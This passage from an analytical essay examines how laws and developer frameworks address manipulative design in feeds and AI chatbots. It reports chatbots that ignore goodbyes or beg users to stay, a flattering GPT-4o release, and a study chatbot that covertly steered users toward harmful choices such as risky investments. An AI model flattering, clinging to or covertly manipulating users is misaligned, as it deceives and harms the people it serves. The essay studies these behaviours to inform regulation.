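According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, breaking these design rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the breach was likely to distort anyone's decision. If the rules applied to Mira and the company gave Daniel no way to turn off the simulated friendship, the authority could act without investigating his depression. However, turning off the friendship might leave very little of a companion app.

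Some members of the European Parliament think an off switch is too weak. Kathleen Van Brempt told The Brussels Times (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*) that it leaves the responsibility with users, although the apps are designed to undermine their choices. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user asks for them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) supports her view, reporting that people often make little use of existing controls over their feeds. But many people did set limits when Allcott and colleagues offered them a tool directly, so an off switch might work better if the app showed it to users instead of burying it in the settings. The act was still a proposal in early December, and Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital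 Fairness Act* (2026) notes that it has yet to go through the EU's legislative procedure.

Two US juries found in 2026 that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users, according to Duffy. A young woman brought one case against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, and New Mexico's attorney general brought the other against Meta. The woman's lawyers focused on the apps' design rather than the posts she saw, because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. They had to persuade the jury that the companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her.

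A verdict about one woman is weak evidence about the average user, since the jury had no control group. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents that may show what they knew. The threat of further trials may also have contributed to Meta's multibillion-dollar settlement with the attorneys general.

### Companion chatbots and age limits

California and New York regulate companion chatbots mainly by requiring companies to tell users certain things and to respond to signs of suicide risk. The draft rules for human-like AI services that Chinese regulators published in December 2025 go further. Australia's minimum age applies to social media accounts rather than chatbots.

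| Place | In force since | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Tell users at the start, and every three hours in a long conversation, that they aren't talking to a human; have a procedure for suicidal users | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Say that the chatbot is AI if people could be misled; have a procedure for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users can sue, for at least $1,000 per violation |
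| China | 15 July 2026 | In the draft: remind users after two hours; let them leave when they ask; don't aim to cause addiction or replace social contact | State regulators |
| Australia | 10 December 2025 | Take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having social media accounts | Fines of up to A$49.5 million |

The American reminders address the wrong problem for many users. People in the experiments described earlier knew they were talking to software, but they still became attached to chatbots or stayed to placate them. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening might also never see California's break reminder. An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. China's draft rule on letting users leave more directly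 addresses the tactics researchers have measured, since it would cover a chatbot that ignores a goodbye or begs the user to stay.

Some evidence on compulsory time limits comes from an earlier Chinese law, which from 2019 restricted minors to 90 minutes of video games on most days. Zendle and colleagues analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy play had become less common (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Their data didn't separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall in heavy play among children.

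Australia's online safety regulator announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of the new age limit. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. The removals don't show that children stopped using social media, because they could open new accounts with a false age or watch videos without an account. Finding out whether the limit made children better off would require comparing them with similar children elsewhere or with those just over the age limit.

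Unlike a limit that each family sets alone, the ban could get a child's friends to leave at the same time, which would avoid the collective trap described earlier. But this works only if most of them actually leave.

### What developers promise

Some AI developers have their own rules about when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. It isn't obvious how to tell from the available measurements whether a model meets this threshold, because the opinion shifts researchers have measured mostly fade within months, and a change of opinion isn't always harmful.

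OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The original framework had tracked persuasion as one of four major risks, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. OpenAI planned to handle the risk instead through its rules for how its models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The ban can restrain customers, but OpenAI decides whether its models follow its rules.

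Ten days after that change, OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Continuing to track persuasion might not have prevented the release, because the old category was about changing people's minds and the new model mostly agreed with them. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, which is closer to the problem with GPT-4o than persuasion was.

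Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. The frameworks can still be useful, because employees and journalists can hold a company to a written threshold. But the company usually chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides what the results mean, and it can drop a category when it wants to.

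### Labels and warnings

The simplest design change is to label AI-written text. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. This response is reasonable, since an argument isn't worse because a machine wrote it, but it means that even an honest, clear label may not protect people from a misleading argument.

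Warnings about a chatbot's aims had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. They worked better against open political argument than against slanted writing assistants.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a more detailed warning. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk investments. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on a reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

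Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points. This 78% reduction is much larger than in most tests of warnings. Participants with the interface also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 compared with 4.3 out of 7), although their intention to follow it fell less than their trust in the chatbot. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages, and in 40.5% they just carried on with the conversation.

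The experiment doesn't show which part of the interface helped, because no group saw only the initial notice. Some participants may have realised what the researchers expected and reported changing their minds less. Nobody used the interface with an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't rule out that it makes people equally suspicious of good advice.

The biggest obstacle is that the interface displayed the tactic and aim the chatbot had to choose before writing each reply, and a real manipulator will not disclose these. The researchers also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other on 100 replies (0.35 to 0.49), and an automatic classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

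Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 900 correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. Users would probably learn to ignore them. Such a tool may be more useful to an auditor, who can check the flagged replies, than to someone asking for advice about their savings.

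### Changing what the system aims for

A company can avoid having to detect manipulation by changing what it rewards. Two changes described earlier looked promising: a feed built from what people say they value, and a penalty on preference shifts, though Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty only on simulated users.

In a review of the public evidence, Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking by engagement is effective at keeping users, but that adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts can keep even more of them. Companies that want to keep users over the long term may therefore have a commercial reason to accept this modest change. The review also found that changes to ranking can reduce bad experiences such as harassment, but rarely affect well-being or polarisation enough to show up in a typical experiment.

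The Commission's demand for less engagement-oriented recommendations looks sensible but vague. Meta could add survey answers to its recommendation formula, give them almost no weight and claim to have complied. A regulator would have to examine the weights or, better, compare what users say about their feeds before and after the change.

### Free speech, paternalism and proof

Companies complain that they can't obey a law against manipulation if nobody can define manipulation. The poor agreement between the two DISARM researchers gives this complaint some force. The lawyer Kate Jones also wrote in *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* (2020) that there was not even a shared vocabulary for discussing the problem. But courts have long applied vague standards such as negligence, and companies can get around precise rules. A company can tell whether it has turned off autoplay,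 but it can also replace autoplay with a feature the rule doesn't mention. A general ban backed by a list of forbidden designs, as in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, is a reasonable compromise.

Free speech protections make manipulation harder to regulate, especially in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as protected expression when it reflects the platform's own standards. The court left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech.

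Jones points out that international human rights law also protects freedom of thought, which includes a right not to have one's thinking manipulated. This right is absolute, unlike the right to free expression. But courts have rarely applied it outside religion and conscience, and they would still have to decide in each case where persuasion becomes manipulation. A cap on how much a chatbot may change people's minds would be a bad rule, since it would also stop chatbots from talking people out of conspiracy theories. Rules about autoplay, break reminders or false claims to be human are easier to defend because they don't depend on which opinions the software promotes.

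Laws that override adults' choices also risk paternalism. Someone who enjoys an endless feed after work loses something if a regulator bans it. The case for interfering is strongest where people want help keeping to their own plans, or would gladly quit if everyone else did. Turning a feature off by default respects both these people and those who enjoy the feature, since anyone who wants it can turn it back on. This is much less intrusive than a ban, and for adults it seems the better place to start.

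The law also has trouble protecting people who don't feel harmed. A Californian who doesn't realise that a chatbot has misled him won't sue, and may even give it a good rating. Even people who do complain may be unable to prove what caused their harm. Suppose a manipulative design raises the yearly risk of severe depression from 2% to 3%. Among a million users, 30,000 would become depressed that year, 10,000 of them because of the design. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that the design caused any particular person's depression is about one in three. Each of the 30,000 could lose a lawsuit that required them to show that the design more likely than not caused their depression, although the company had harmed thousands of them.

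A regulator that can order experiments could detect the 10,000 cases without knowing who they were. It could also act before the harm was certain, as the DSA allows, but it might then force companies to remove harmless designs. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. Regulators could reduce the dilemma by first applying a design rule to randomly chosen users, and extending it only if those users turned out better off.
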